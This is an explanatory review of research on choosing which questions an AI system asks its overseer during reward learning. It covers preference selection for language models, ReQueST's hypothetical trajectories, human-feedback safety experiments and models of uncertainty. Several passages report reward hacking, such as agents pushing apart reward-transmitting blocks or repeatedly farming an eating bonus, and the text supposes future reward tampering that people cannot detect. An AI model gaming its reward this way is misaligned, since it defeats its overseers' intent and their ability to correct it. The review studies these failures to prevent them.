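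Developers of language models usually ask an overseer, or a reward model standing in for one, which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Choosing which responses to compare is an old idea. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons of short clips, and had the agents ask about pairs that several reward models ranked differently. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, reports that this method did better than random questions on some tasks, no better on others and worse on a few. Christiano's group left the method out of its next system. Clarke's experiments suggested that the benefit depends on how many comparisons it takes to train a good reward model and on how often the agent produces an informative trajectory.

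By 2024, several groups were applying the idea to language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) estimate that selected comparisons in this literature matched the results of two to five times as many ordinary ones. They claim a much larger gain for their own method, developed at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, a language model with nine billion parameters writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict the probability that the overseer would prefer one response to another. The system then asks the overseer about the pair on which these predictions vary most.

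The variance of the predicted choice is a better guide than the variance of the reward. If the networks' estimates of how much better one response is range from 4 to 8, they all predict that the overseer will choose it at least 98% of the time, so there is little point in asking. If the estimates range from −1 to 1, they vary less, but the predictions range from 27% to 73%. For a prompt asking whether a remark was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

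With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. This tenfold gain reflects both the choice of questions and continual updating of the model. The conventional system collected all its comparisons on responses from the original model, while the new one kept updating the model and asking about its latest responses. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that kept updating but chose pairs at random. They write that updating and question choice each brought enormous gains, but give no separate figure for question choice. They also predict, by extrapolating from fitted curves, that a million comparisons would match a billion conventional ones. Their overseer was a larger reward model trained on human choices, so the savings in human labels are untested.

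Zhao and Jun develop the same intuition mathematically. Their method divides the uncertainty about each pair's difference in reward by the estimated size of that difference, and asks about the pair with the highest ratio. Many existing methods instead ask about the pair whose difference has the widest confidence interval, but an interval from 1 to 9 already shows which response is better, while a narrower one from −0.5 to 0.5 does not. They report that their method needs fewer labels than earlier methods on real preference data. However, it aims to rank every pair correctly, and an agent seeking a high reward loses little by getting close pairs wrong. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as many answers as detecting a difference of 1, and a mistake about it loses only 0.01.

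### When random comparisons do as well

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), compared selection rules on the same prompts. Thirty language models wrote responses, each rule picked two responses per prompt, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting data to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model.

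| Pair chosen for each prompt | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are each likely to be best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
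| One from a large model, one from a small model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, the most uncertain comparisons were worse than random ones. Pairs with a large gap in quality did far better, even though their answers are the easiest to predict, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat 60,000 random pairs. In the last row, the researchers assumed that the large model's response was better without having anyone judge the pairs, and this gave the best fine-tuned model.

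These results seem to conflict with value-of-information reasoning because DPO uses comparisons differently from an agent that updates its beliefs. Such an agent gains nothing from an answer it could have predicted, but DPO trains on each comparison, and a clear example of a good response next to a bad one can improve the model even if the verdict is predictable. The reward model's results fit the theory more closely, since a reward model has to learn what the overseer thinks. For the reward model, the assumed verdicts did much worse than random pairs. Asking about the most uncertain comparisons did slightly better than random, though by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. The data savings were also smaller, as a reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the complete original dataset.

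In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent gain from selecting comparisons rather than drawing them at random, even for fine-tuning. They used DPO to train four models with up to seven billion parameters on comparisons of the models' own latest responses. Their selection rule, adapted from 2024 work, picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs whose rewards, as assigned by the model itself, differ most. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, one model beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% of the time after training on selected pairs. Selection helped mainly where training was unstable. One small model lost about 10 percentage points of benchmark accuracy on average with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but lost none with selected pairs.

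The rule that Oh and colleagues tested does not estimate the value of an answer, or even how uncertain the model is about the overseer's verdict, so their null result is weak evidence about whether calculating that value directly would help. The result does conflict with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where selecting responses with large quality gaps worked well. One possible reason is that responses from 30 different models vary much more in quality than responses from a single model. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own latest responses are already such good training data that selecting among them adds little.

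Selection also lengthened each cycle of asking and training from 9 seconds to 181. That is a large slowdown when another model supplies the verdicts almost for free. If the overseer were a doctor, whose time is far more expensive than a few minutes of computing, even a modest reduction in questions could justify the delay.

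## Asking about dangerous behaviour without performing it

Krueger's agents had to take an action before they could ask for its reward, and Christiano's group asked people to compare clips of what their agents had already done. A robot that learns in either way has to drive into a ditch before anyone can tell it that this is bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method in which the agent asks people about imaginary behaviour instead.

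They illustrate the idea with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit the people on its track unless the driver diverts it onto another. Suppose in every case the agent has met, one track was empty or the train was already on the track with fewer people. A driver who wants the fewest deaths and a driver who refuses to kill anyone deliberately would act alike in all these cases, so the agent could not tell them apart however many labels it received for such cases. It could tell them apart by asking a single question about a train heading for five people, with one person on the other track.

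### The three stages

1. **Learn a model of the environment.** The designers collect trajectories without involving the overseer, and train a model to predict the next state from the present state and action. Reddy and colleagues used trajectories of random actions. Where states are images, a neural network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers.
2. **Ask about hypothetical trajectories.** A program searches for an imaginary trajectory that would make a useful question. The overseer labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels train a reward model. This repeats until the overseer is satisfied with the reward model.
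3. **Deploy an agent that plans.** The agent uses the environment model to simulate possible plans, takes the first action of the plan with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

The search in the second stage looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Each candidate trajectory τ is scored by J + λ log p(τ). J is an acquisition function, which scores how useful the overseer's labels would be. The likelihood p(τ) comes from the environment model, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose one candidate has J = 5 and log p = −20, and a more ordinary one has J = 3 and log p = −5. The first scores higher when λ = 0 (5 to 3), but the second scores higher when λ = 0.2 (2 to 1).

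The likelihood includes the probability of the starting state and of each change of state given the action taken, but not the probability of the actions themselves, so behaviour the agent would almost never choose is not penalised. The search can therefore easily find a harm that follows directly from a rare action. But if the harm also needs a one-in-a-billion event, such as a particular mechanical failure, that event lowers log p by about 21. With λ = 1, the search would pick such a trajectory only if it raised J by more than that.

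Reddy and colleagues fixed the rewards for the three labels (good, neutral and unsafe) in advance, so the overseer's labels do not determine how bad an unsafe state is. The agent averages these rewards, weighted by the reward model's probability for each label. In their navigation task, good was worth 1 and unsafe −10, so the agent would rate a state that might be either as worse than neutral once the chance that it was unsafe passed 1 in 11. In their driving task, good was worth 10 and unsafe −1, to keep the car from driving too timidly, so that chance had to pass 10 in 11.

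### Stand-ins for the value of an answer

Reddy and colleagues write that they would ideally have chosen questions by value of information, measured in the environment where the agent will eventually operate. They could not, because nobody knows that environment in advance. The calculation would also require averaging over all possible trajectories under the best policy for the updated reward model. In a nine-cell grid, Expected Myopic Gain could compute a new plan for every reply, but that is infeasible when every state is an image.

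They use four acquisition functions instead, and generate a separate trajectory for each.

| Trajectory to ask about | Purpose | Relation to value of information, according to Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain (several reward models disagree about it) | Get labels likely to change the reward model's predictions | A stand-in |
| Highest predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good | A useful heuristic, since fixing such errors improves the agent |
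| Lowest predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe states to the training data | Not a stand-in, but helpful in practice |
| Most novel (least like earlier queries) | Cover the range of possible behaviour | A naive stand-in |

Asking about the trajectory with the highest predicted reward comes closest to testing the agent's decision, because the agent will do whatever the reward model rates highest. If the overseer labels that behaviour as bad, the agent changes its plan. Uncertainty is a weaker guide to what to ask, since the reward models' predictions may differ on things that don't affect the decision, such as the delivery robot's swamp. Confirming that a crash is bad doesn't help an agent that already expected this, unless it uses a neural network, which needs examples of unsafe states to recognise them reliably.

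### A trap that the other agents never saw

In all three experiments, a program acted as the overseer. The other methods in the main comparison could ask only about real trajectories from the training environment, which they produced either by acting at random or by pursuing the highest predicted reward.

The simplest experiment was to classify handwritten digits, which involved no sequence of actions. The training environment contained the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than asking about training images, because Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on all ten digits, so it could generate ones absent from the training environment.

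In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. It starts training in the lower left corner, where it soon finds the goal and has little reason to go near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get round the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The other methods' reward models recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's agent was less reliable at the task itself, with a success rate of roughly 60% to 80% according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a summary for DeepMind by Leike and Reddy (2019).

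Reddy and colleagues chose the two starting points to create this gap. When they tested the agents from the training start, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. They also programmed in the rules of movement, so the agent didn't have to learn an environment model. Each question concerned a single jump from the start to any point on the map. A method that asked about random points learned more slowly than ReQueST but could also find the trap. Most of the advantage in this task therefore seems to come from being free to ask about places the agent has not visited, with the acquisition functions reducing the number of questions.

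The same task shows how a reward-maximising query can expose reward hacking, in which an agent earns high predicted reward for behaviour the overseer does not want. The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations that moved up and to the right, from neutral states into the goal. It extrapolated that going further in that direction would earn even more reward, so the first reward-maximising queries landed in the far corner, beyond the goal. The overseer labelled them neutral before any agent could act on the error, correcting a mistake that the other methods left uncorrected.

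The third experiment used Car Racing, a top-down video game in which a car should cover new road and stay off the grass. Training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST's agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700 in Leike and Reddy's chart, while the others stayed below 1,000. The other agents rarely asked about driving off the road, so their reward models could not reliably distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Reddy and colleagues also tested the effect of removing one acquisition function at a time. In Car Racing, performance fell most without the function that minimizes predicted reward, the only one they do not regard as a proxy for value of information. In the other two tasks, removing the function that maximizes uncertainty hurt more.

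### Realistic questions and informative ones

The best λ differed between the tasks. For the digits, an intermediate value worked best, because somewhat unrealistic images helped prepare the classifier for digits it had not been trained on. In navigation, λ = 0 worked, and the only alternative Reddy and colleagues tried, λ = ∞, did not. That setting forces every trajectory to follow the environment model's predictions. They had designed the task so that it should fail, since a trajectory that obeys the speed limit cannot reach the trap in one step.

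In Car Racing, λ = ∞, which restricts the search to realistic situations, worked best. The car would face the same conditions in the test as in training, so it had little to learn from unrealistic situations, and a person can find it hard to judge whether a distorted picture shows good driving. The search could still choose the car's actions, so it could still steer the car onto the grass.

Choosing λ is harder for a designer who is worried about a rare event. A high λ steers the search away from trajectories to which the environment model assigns low probability, while a low λ allows trajectories that could not happen or that the overseer cannot interpret. The right setting depends on how much deployment conditions will differ from those in training, which the designer may not know.

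### Human overseers and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated overseer with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their agent sees an arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens with a switch. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

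Twenty contractors, told to avoid the danger, spent 160 hours exploring the arenas, and their 15,000 trajectories trained the environment model. One contractor spent only eight hours judging 500 imaginary clips of random behaviour, drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. A reward model trained on these curves then guided a search for 200 more clips with very high or very low predicted reward, which took another two hours to judge.

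Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with a standard reinforcement learning agent that received +1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. ReQueST's agent ate two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the penalty for a fall was raised to 5 or 10, the standard agent failed to learn the task.

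In another version, two red blocks transmitted the reward, and the distance between them determined how much the agent received. The standard agent barely performed the task and instead pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode. ReQueST's agent took its reward from the model of the contractors' judgements, in which touching a block was bad, and it was the only agent that could do the task. It still touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge in the first version, because the blocks were hard to avoid in small arenas.

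Reward hacking recurred in a different form. The contractors' scores rose as the agent neared an apple, so an agent that maximised them would have stood beside the apple forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus for eating, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose above a threshold and then dropped suddenly. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high-reward clips maximised the learned reward without the bonus, so it did not target this behaviour.

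### Where the environment model comes from

ReQueST's agent can learn that a state is unsafe without entering it, but training its environment model requires visiting enough states, and doing this by random exploration can itself cause harm. Reddy and colleagues point out that the same model can serve many later tasks, so this one-off harm is spread over all of them. That argument is reasonable when the harm is minor, such as a dented car, but weak when people could die. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations by experts or records of past failures.

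Rahtz and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to avoid danger from safe data alone. They removed every trajectory in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained new environment models and collected new judgements. The agents were about as safe as before. Contractors were to give the lowest score whenever the agent came too close to an edge or a block, so the reward model could learn to penalise getting close even though the environment model's training data contained no falls. This works only if there is a visible stage between safety and harm. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is no such stage between a safe grip and a broken cup. Training on plastic cups might help, if the model generalises.

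An environment model that leaves out the harm makes the overseer's answer misleading. In the earlier choice between acting and abstaining, a perfect answer was worth 0.20. Let d be the probability that a clip of a harmful action shows the harm. If the overseer judges every clip correctly, the question is worth 0.20 × d. At d = 0, the overseer sees a harmless clip and truthfully calls it harmless, so an agent that trusts its environment model wrongly concludes that the action is safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes this failure in robots that use learned simulators to decide when to intervene. The simulator may predict a benign outcome for an unsafe action, which delays the intervention.

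Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by penalising simulated trajectories whose consequences are uncertain. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns an environment model from existing records and asks for comparisons of simulated trajectories from rival candidate policies, much as IDRL does. It is still optimistic about uncertain rewards when choosing questions. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, it needed 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons among recorded trajectories took 642, and a method that could experiment on the simulated patients took 75.

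Questions about reward cannot repair a poor environment model. If the designer will accept a loss of ε, and errors in the environment model already account for ε_T of it, the number of comparisons the agent needs in Pace and colleagues' analysis grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε = 20, an agent whose environment model accounts for a loss of 10 needs four times as many comparisons as one with a perfect model, and an agent whose model accounts for 15 needs 16 times as many. If the model accounts for more than 20, their analysis doesn't guarantee that any number of comparisons would be enough. A cautious agent will also tend neither to ask about an unfamiliar region nor to go there, even if it is harmless.

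### Whether people recognise the danger

The overseer has to see the harm in a clip to label it. In the 3D study, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The contractors had instructions to score a clip as 0 if it was too blurred to make out, the same score as for a view of an empty wall. A danger in such a clip would therefore have entered the training data as neutral.

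Sharper images would not help people recognise harms that they would miss even in a perfect picture. Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards that people cannot detect. The plagiarised essay is already an example of a harm that people can miss, and a hypothetical query about it would still have to include the book.

Errors about dangerous clips also do more damage than other errors. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a Car Racing agent on people's comparisons of imaginary clips, and gave more weight to a preference when one of the clips was unsafe. The agent slowed down for turns and left the road less often than one trained on ordinary comparisons, though it tended to earn less reward. It still drove well when the researchers corrupted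 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it tolerated some errors at rates up to about 10%, but its performance collapsed beyond 15%.

### Letting a person look for the danger

Kazantzidis and colleagues also ran ReQueST in Car Racing with human users, and found that the search for informative trajectories was slow. Each 50-step trajectory took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate. Their best ReQueST model needed 75 trajectories, so the overseer spent about four hours waiting, in addition to about 100 minutes labelling.

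A person replaced the search by playing the game inside the learned simulator and deliberately driving badly some of the time. Ten games took five minutes. With the same kind of labels as ReQueST, the resulting agent earned more reward than ReQueST's, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). It drove on the grass about as often. The person's clips were also more varied.

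ReQueST's search can find dangerous behaviour that a person would not think to look for, and its clips covered a few kinds of situation that the person's clips missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these are probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritise. That may be right for a driving game, but rare situations are the reason for asking hypothetical questions about serious harms. As a compromise, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose having a person provide most of the clips and using a few rounds of automatic search to look for gaps.

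### Newer environment models

Environment models have improved greatly since 2019, but their developers have mostly used them to train policies rather than to ask overseers questions. Dreamer 4, the system in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), improves its policy entirely inside a learned video model. It learns its reward model from a dataset that already contains rewards, so nobody has to judge imagined behaviour. Kazantzidis and colleagues do ask people, but they used a simple environment model similar to the one in the original Car Racing experiment.

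Better models still make errors in the states where ReQueST would use them most. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that errors compound along the trajectories a policy chooses, and that a fixed simulator fails most often in states the policy visits only after it has changed. A search for extreme predicted rewards is likely to lead to such states. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which uses learned simulators to help robots retain old skills, reports that one of its simulators was not accurate enough for policy optimisation, so its developers did not train a reward model in that simulator.

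Developers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what really happens. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) does this for robots by pairing each generated video with a record of the same actions from the same starting state, which shows whether rewards predicted from the video can be trusted. Checking predictions about a dangerous action this way would require performing the action.

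## The uncertainty models the calculation needs

The earlier examples started from given probabilities, such as a 1% chance that an action is harmful. A trained agent has to estimate these probabilities itself, from the answers it has received, for actions nobody listed in advance.

The agent needs probabilities over whole reward functions, because it has to work out what it would do if each were true. These probabilities must also link related actions, so that the overseer's verdict on copying changes what the agent expects to hear about paraphrasing. To estimate what it would learn from an answer, the agent needs a model of how the overseer's answers relate to the truth. Its probabilities for rare, severe harms also have to be roughly right, because an agent that puts the chance of harm much too low will assign little value to asking.

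### Ignorance and noise

An agent may be unable to predict an overseer's answer because it does not know what the overseer values. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as answers arrive. The answers may also vary in ways the agent could never learn to predict, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or noise.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for language reward models, gives the standard way to separate the two. Let Y be 1 if the overseer prefers the first of two responses and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the unknown reward function. Then

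Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term on the right measures how much the predicted choice differs between the reward functions the agent considers possible, and the second measures the noise under each function, averaged across them.

Suppose an agent predicts a 50% chance that the overseer will prefer the first of two summaries, and the same for two jokes. It knows that the summaries are equally good, so all of the variance, 0.25, is noise. One of the jokes may be offensive, so the overseer would pick the first either 95% or 5% of the time, and the agent does not know which. The variance is still 0.25, but 0.2025 of it is epistemic. Asking about the jokes will probably show which is better, while asking about the summaries cannot improve the agent's choice.

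An ordinary reward model produces one score for each response. In the value-of-information calculation, this is equivalent to assigning probability 1 to a single reward function. Bayes' rule leaves that probability unchanged whatever the overseer replies, so no reply changes the best policy and every question has zero value. The model still predicts how often the overseer will choose each response, but it would predict 50% for both the summaries and the jokes. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), standard reward models of this type provide no principled measure of uncertainty.

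### Counting harmless cases

The simplest remedy is a table. For each type of action, the agent stores the number of harmful cases and the number of harmless ones, and each answer adds one to a count. Statisticians call such a table conjugate, because the belief after an answer has the same mathematical form as the belief before it. If the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate of harm from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next case is harmful is

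(harmful cases + 1) / (all cases + 2).

After 998 harmless cases and no harmful ones, the agent's probability of harm is 1/1,000. If a harmless action has a reward of 1 and a harmful one a penalty of 20, acting has an expected reward of 0.979. A perfect answer about the next case would prevent the penalty once in 1,000 times, so it is worth 0.02. If the penalty is 500, acting still has an expected reward of 0.499, but the answer is worth 0.5. If asking has a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask only in the second case, although its probability of harm is the same in both.

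These values depend heavily on the prior. An agent that initially put the average chance of harm at 1%, with most of its probability on rates close to zero, could estimate the chance at about 1 in 100,000 after the same 998 harmless cases. It would value the two answers at 0.0002 and 0.005, and would not ask for either. The record is weak evidence about which agent is right, because a run of 998 harmless cases would occur 37% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, and 99% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000.

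The table also treats all cases of one type as alike, so the agent can't distinguish the harmful ones and sees the variation as noise. Learning the exact long-run rate of harm would remove all the agent's epistemic uncertainty, but would be worth practically nothing if the penalty for harm is 20, and only about 0.07 if it is 500. The value of 0.5 comes from an overseer who can inspect the particular case. An agent that dismisses variation as noise may therefore overlook a useful question if the overseer can see something missing from the agent's description of the case.

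A table works poorly when the agent meets many different situations, because an answer about one entry doesn't change the estimates for the others. Under the uniform prior, the agent assigns a 1/2 chance of harm to an action it has never seen, even if that action closely resembles one the overseer has approved a thousand times.

### Letting one answer inform another

A Gaussian process lets an answer about one action also update the agent's estimates for other actions. The agent stores every question it has asked, the answers, and a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the rewards of any two actions based on how similar they are. Suppose the agent expects rewards μ₁ and μ₂ from two actions, with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance C. An answer y about the first action, with noise variance σ², changes the expected reward of the second by C(y − μ₁)/(v₁ + σ²) and lowers its variance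 by C²/(v₁ + σ²).

For example, suppose copying and paraphrase each have a variance of 1. A noiseless answer about copying reduces the variance for paraphrase to 0.19 if their covariance is 0.9, but only to 0.99 if it is 0.1.

Suppose the agent has ruled out copying and is deciding between a paraphrase and an original essay. It expects the paraphrase to be better by m, and an answer would move that estimate up or down with a standard deviation of s. The value of the answer is

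s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. With m = 1, a perfect answer about the paraphrase is worth 0.083. A perfect answer about copying is worth 0.060 if the covariance is 0.9, and practically nothing if it is 0.1. The designer's choice of kernel therefore decides which questions look worth asking. A kernel that compares essays by their wording will treat an essay copied from an obscure book much like any other good essay.

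Gaussian beliefs are also badly suited to rare harms. After many rewards of 1, an agent might expect another reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reward of −20 would then be 210 standard deviations away, so the agent would treat it as impossible. The standard calculation also takes about 1,000 times as long with ten times as many answers.

### Several reward models at once

Neural networks can learn what makes two actions similar instead of relying on a kernel. Developers most often estimate their uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights and sometimes train on different samples of the answers. The agent can treat each member as a possible reward function with equal probability. To estimate a question's value, it works out how likely each reply is under each member, gives more weight to the members that fit the reply, and checks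 whether its best policy changes. After the agent receives a real answer, developers usually train all the members on it.

*RewardUQ* tests two kinds of ensemble. One consists of 20 small networks on top of a single language model. The other has eight members, each with its own small adjustments to all the language model's layers. During training, one penalty keeps each member close to its random starting point, which preserves variety among the members. A second penalty keeps the scores centred on zero, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Without this second penalty, two members could agree on every comparison while one scored all responses 10 points higher, and the agent would mistake this constant gap for disagreement.

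A small ensemble measures uncertainty imprecisely. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. Five members also cannot represent a chance of harm between zero and 20%. Even if 100 members were drawn independently from a correct posterior with a 1% chance of harm, there would be a 37% chance that none of them predicted it.

Adding models to an ensemble does not help if they all share a mistake. Five reward models trained on the scores of an overseer who never noticed the copying might value the plagiarised essay at 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and the honest one at 0.6. All five give the plagiarised essay the higher value, so no reply the agent considers possible would change its choice, and it values a perfect answer at exactly zero. It submits the plagiarised essay without asking, for a true expected reward of −1.1 once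 the penalty for plagiarism is included. Asking the right question would have gained it 1.7. If each model had an independent 50% chance of missing the harm, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time, but models trained on the same scores do not make independent mistakes.

Dropout can replace an ensemble and needs less memory, because the agent stores only one network. The agent switches off a random selection of the network's units each time it makes a prediction. The predictions vary, and the agent uses them as it would use predictions from the members of an ensemble. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the final layer of a language model, with 20 random selections per prediction. All 20 use the same weights, so they can easily be wrong in the same way. The amount of variation also depends on the fraction of units switched off, which the designer sets and which does not automatically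 fall as the agent learns more.

Developers have mostly used ensembles to penalise uncertain responses. Hahami and colleagues review early studies in which the agent received the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They show that all three approximate a single formula, −t × log E[e^(−r/t)], where r is the reward and a smaller t makes the agent more cautious. Suppose eight of ten members score an action 1 and two score it −2, while abstaining is worth 0. With t = 1, the formula gives −0.57 and the agent abstains, although the average score is 0.4. If the agent asked a perfect overseer instead, it could expect 0.8 before subtracting the query cost. When all ten members share a mistake, the formula gives no useful penalty.

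### Uncertainty in the last layer

A language model turns each response into a long list of numbers, or features, z. A reward model combines these into a score, θᵀz, where θ is a list of weights. In a last-layer Bayesian method, the agent treats the features as fixed and keeps a Gaussian belief about the weights. The agent stores its best estimate of θ and a matrix H that records how much it has learned about each combination of features.

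H starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. Each comparison between a preferred response z⁺ and a rejected one z⁻ adds

w × (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

and the standard deviation of a response's score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). This is a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the most probable weights.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and originality, and H starts as the identity matrix. After 99 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit in accuracy only, with w = 1, the standard deviation of the weight on accuracy has fallen from 1 to 0.1, but the standard deviation of the weight on originality is still 1. One such comparison for originality would lower it to 0.71. H also gives the covariance between any two scores, so the agent can calculate the value of an answer with the same formula as for a Gaussian process.

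In the full method, w is larger for close comparisons. It is 0.25 when the two responses have equal scores and about 0.018 when their scores differ by 4, because the overseer's choice is then easy to predict. The weights change whenever the estimate of θ changes, so H has to be recomputed after every answer, which is slow. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving the weights out. This makes updates fast, but the agent then treats answers to predictable and close comparisons as equally informative.

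The method cannot represent uncertainty about anything missing from the features. If the language model gives a copied essay and an original one the same features, both essays get the same score and standard deviation, however many questions the agent asks. A single bell curve also cannot represent a case where two explanations of the overseer's verdicts are plausible but nothing between them is.

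The scale of the standard deviation also matters. *RewardUQ* sets its confidence bounds two standard deviations from the predicted score for the ensemble of 20 small networks and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the last-layer method. An error in the scale does not affect a rule that only ranks questions, because multiplying every standard deviation by four leaves the order unchanged. But an agent deciding whether any question is worth asking needs an accurate scale. In the paraphrase example, reducing s from 1 to 0.25 lowers the value of the answer from 0.083 to about 0.000002.

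### Predicting several answers together

Suppose an agent has ten copied essays and estimates a 50% chance that the overseer objects to each one. If the overseer decides each case separately, asking about one essay reveals nothing about the other nine, but if the overseer objects either to all copying or to none, one answer tells the agent about all ten. The individual predictions are the same in both cases, so the agent needs a joint prediction, which gives the probability of each combination of answers, to distinguish them.

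*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed for joint predictions. It adds a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one. The epinet receives a random input along with the main network's features, and each random input produces a different complete set of predictions. An agent can therefore sample any number of possible reward functions and treat them like members of an ensemble. Ordinary training on new answers updates the epinet.

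*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compared several uncertainty methods on prediction problems. After tuning, most of them were about as good at individual predictions as an ordinary network with no uncertainty estimate. They differed clearly when they had to predict ten answers jointly, and the methods with better joint predictions also made better decisions. The epinet matched large ensembles with far less computation. Scoring one prediction at a time could therefore miss the differences that matter most to an agent choosing questions. These results come from artificial problems, however. An epinet also still depends on the features of its main network, so it may overlook the same harms as a last-layer method.

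### Modelling the person who answers

An agent also needs to know how much to trust a reply. In the simplest model, the overseer makes random errors at a known rate. If the overseer is right 90% of the time, each answer of "harmless" divides the odds of harm by nine.

Myers and colleagues model comparisons with the Boltzmann model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in value between the two options multiplied by β, the overseer's precision. At β = 0 the overseer chooses at random, and at high β almost always picks the better option. Myers and colleagues set β by hand to suit the scale of the rewards and their own view of how accurate people are.

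A wrong β makes the agent too confident or too cautious. Suppose one option is better by 1, the agent doesn't know which, and the overseer is right only 60% of the time. Of ten answers, six favour the first option and four the second. An agent with the right β concludes that the first option is 69% likely to be better. An agent with β = 5, which expects the overseer to be right more than 99% of the time, reaches 99.995% from the same answers. Such an accurate overseer would almost never split six to four, but an agent with a fixed β can't use that evidence to revise it.

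Unlike random errors, systematic errors do not tend to cancel out over many answers. Suppose an overseer cannot see a certain type of harm and always calls it harmless. The agent assumes that each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If it starts from a 1% chance of harm, three answers of "harmless" lower its estimate to 0.0014%. If harm reduces reward by 20, the agent now values even a perfect answer at only 0.0003, so it stops asking.

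The agent can guard against this by modeling the possibility of a blind spot. If it allows a 10% chance that the overseer would say "harmless" whatever the truth, the same three answers leave the chance of harm at about 0.13%, nearly 100 times higher. Asking the same overseer again would not help much, but an answer from someone with a different view of the case could be worth 0.027. The designers have to think of blind spots in advance, but they do not have to know which harms the overseer misses.

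The way developers record answers can add another error. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training on comparisons gives the same label to a response that wins 51% of the time and one that wins 99%. A reward model then has to infer from other cases how much people disagree. The researchers recommend recording annotators' confidence and training on it.

When two sources of evidence conflict, at least one model of the answerer must be wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. If the agent multiplies the evidence from both sources, as Bayes' rule requires when they are independent, every explanation can end up with a very low probability. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 may produce nonsense.

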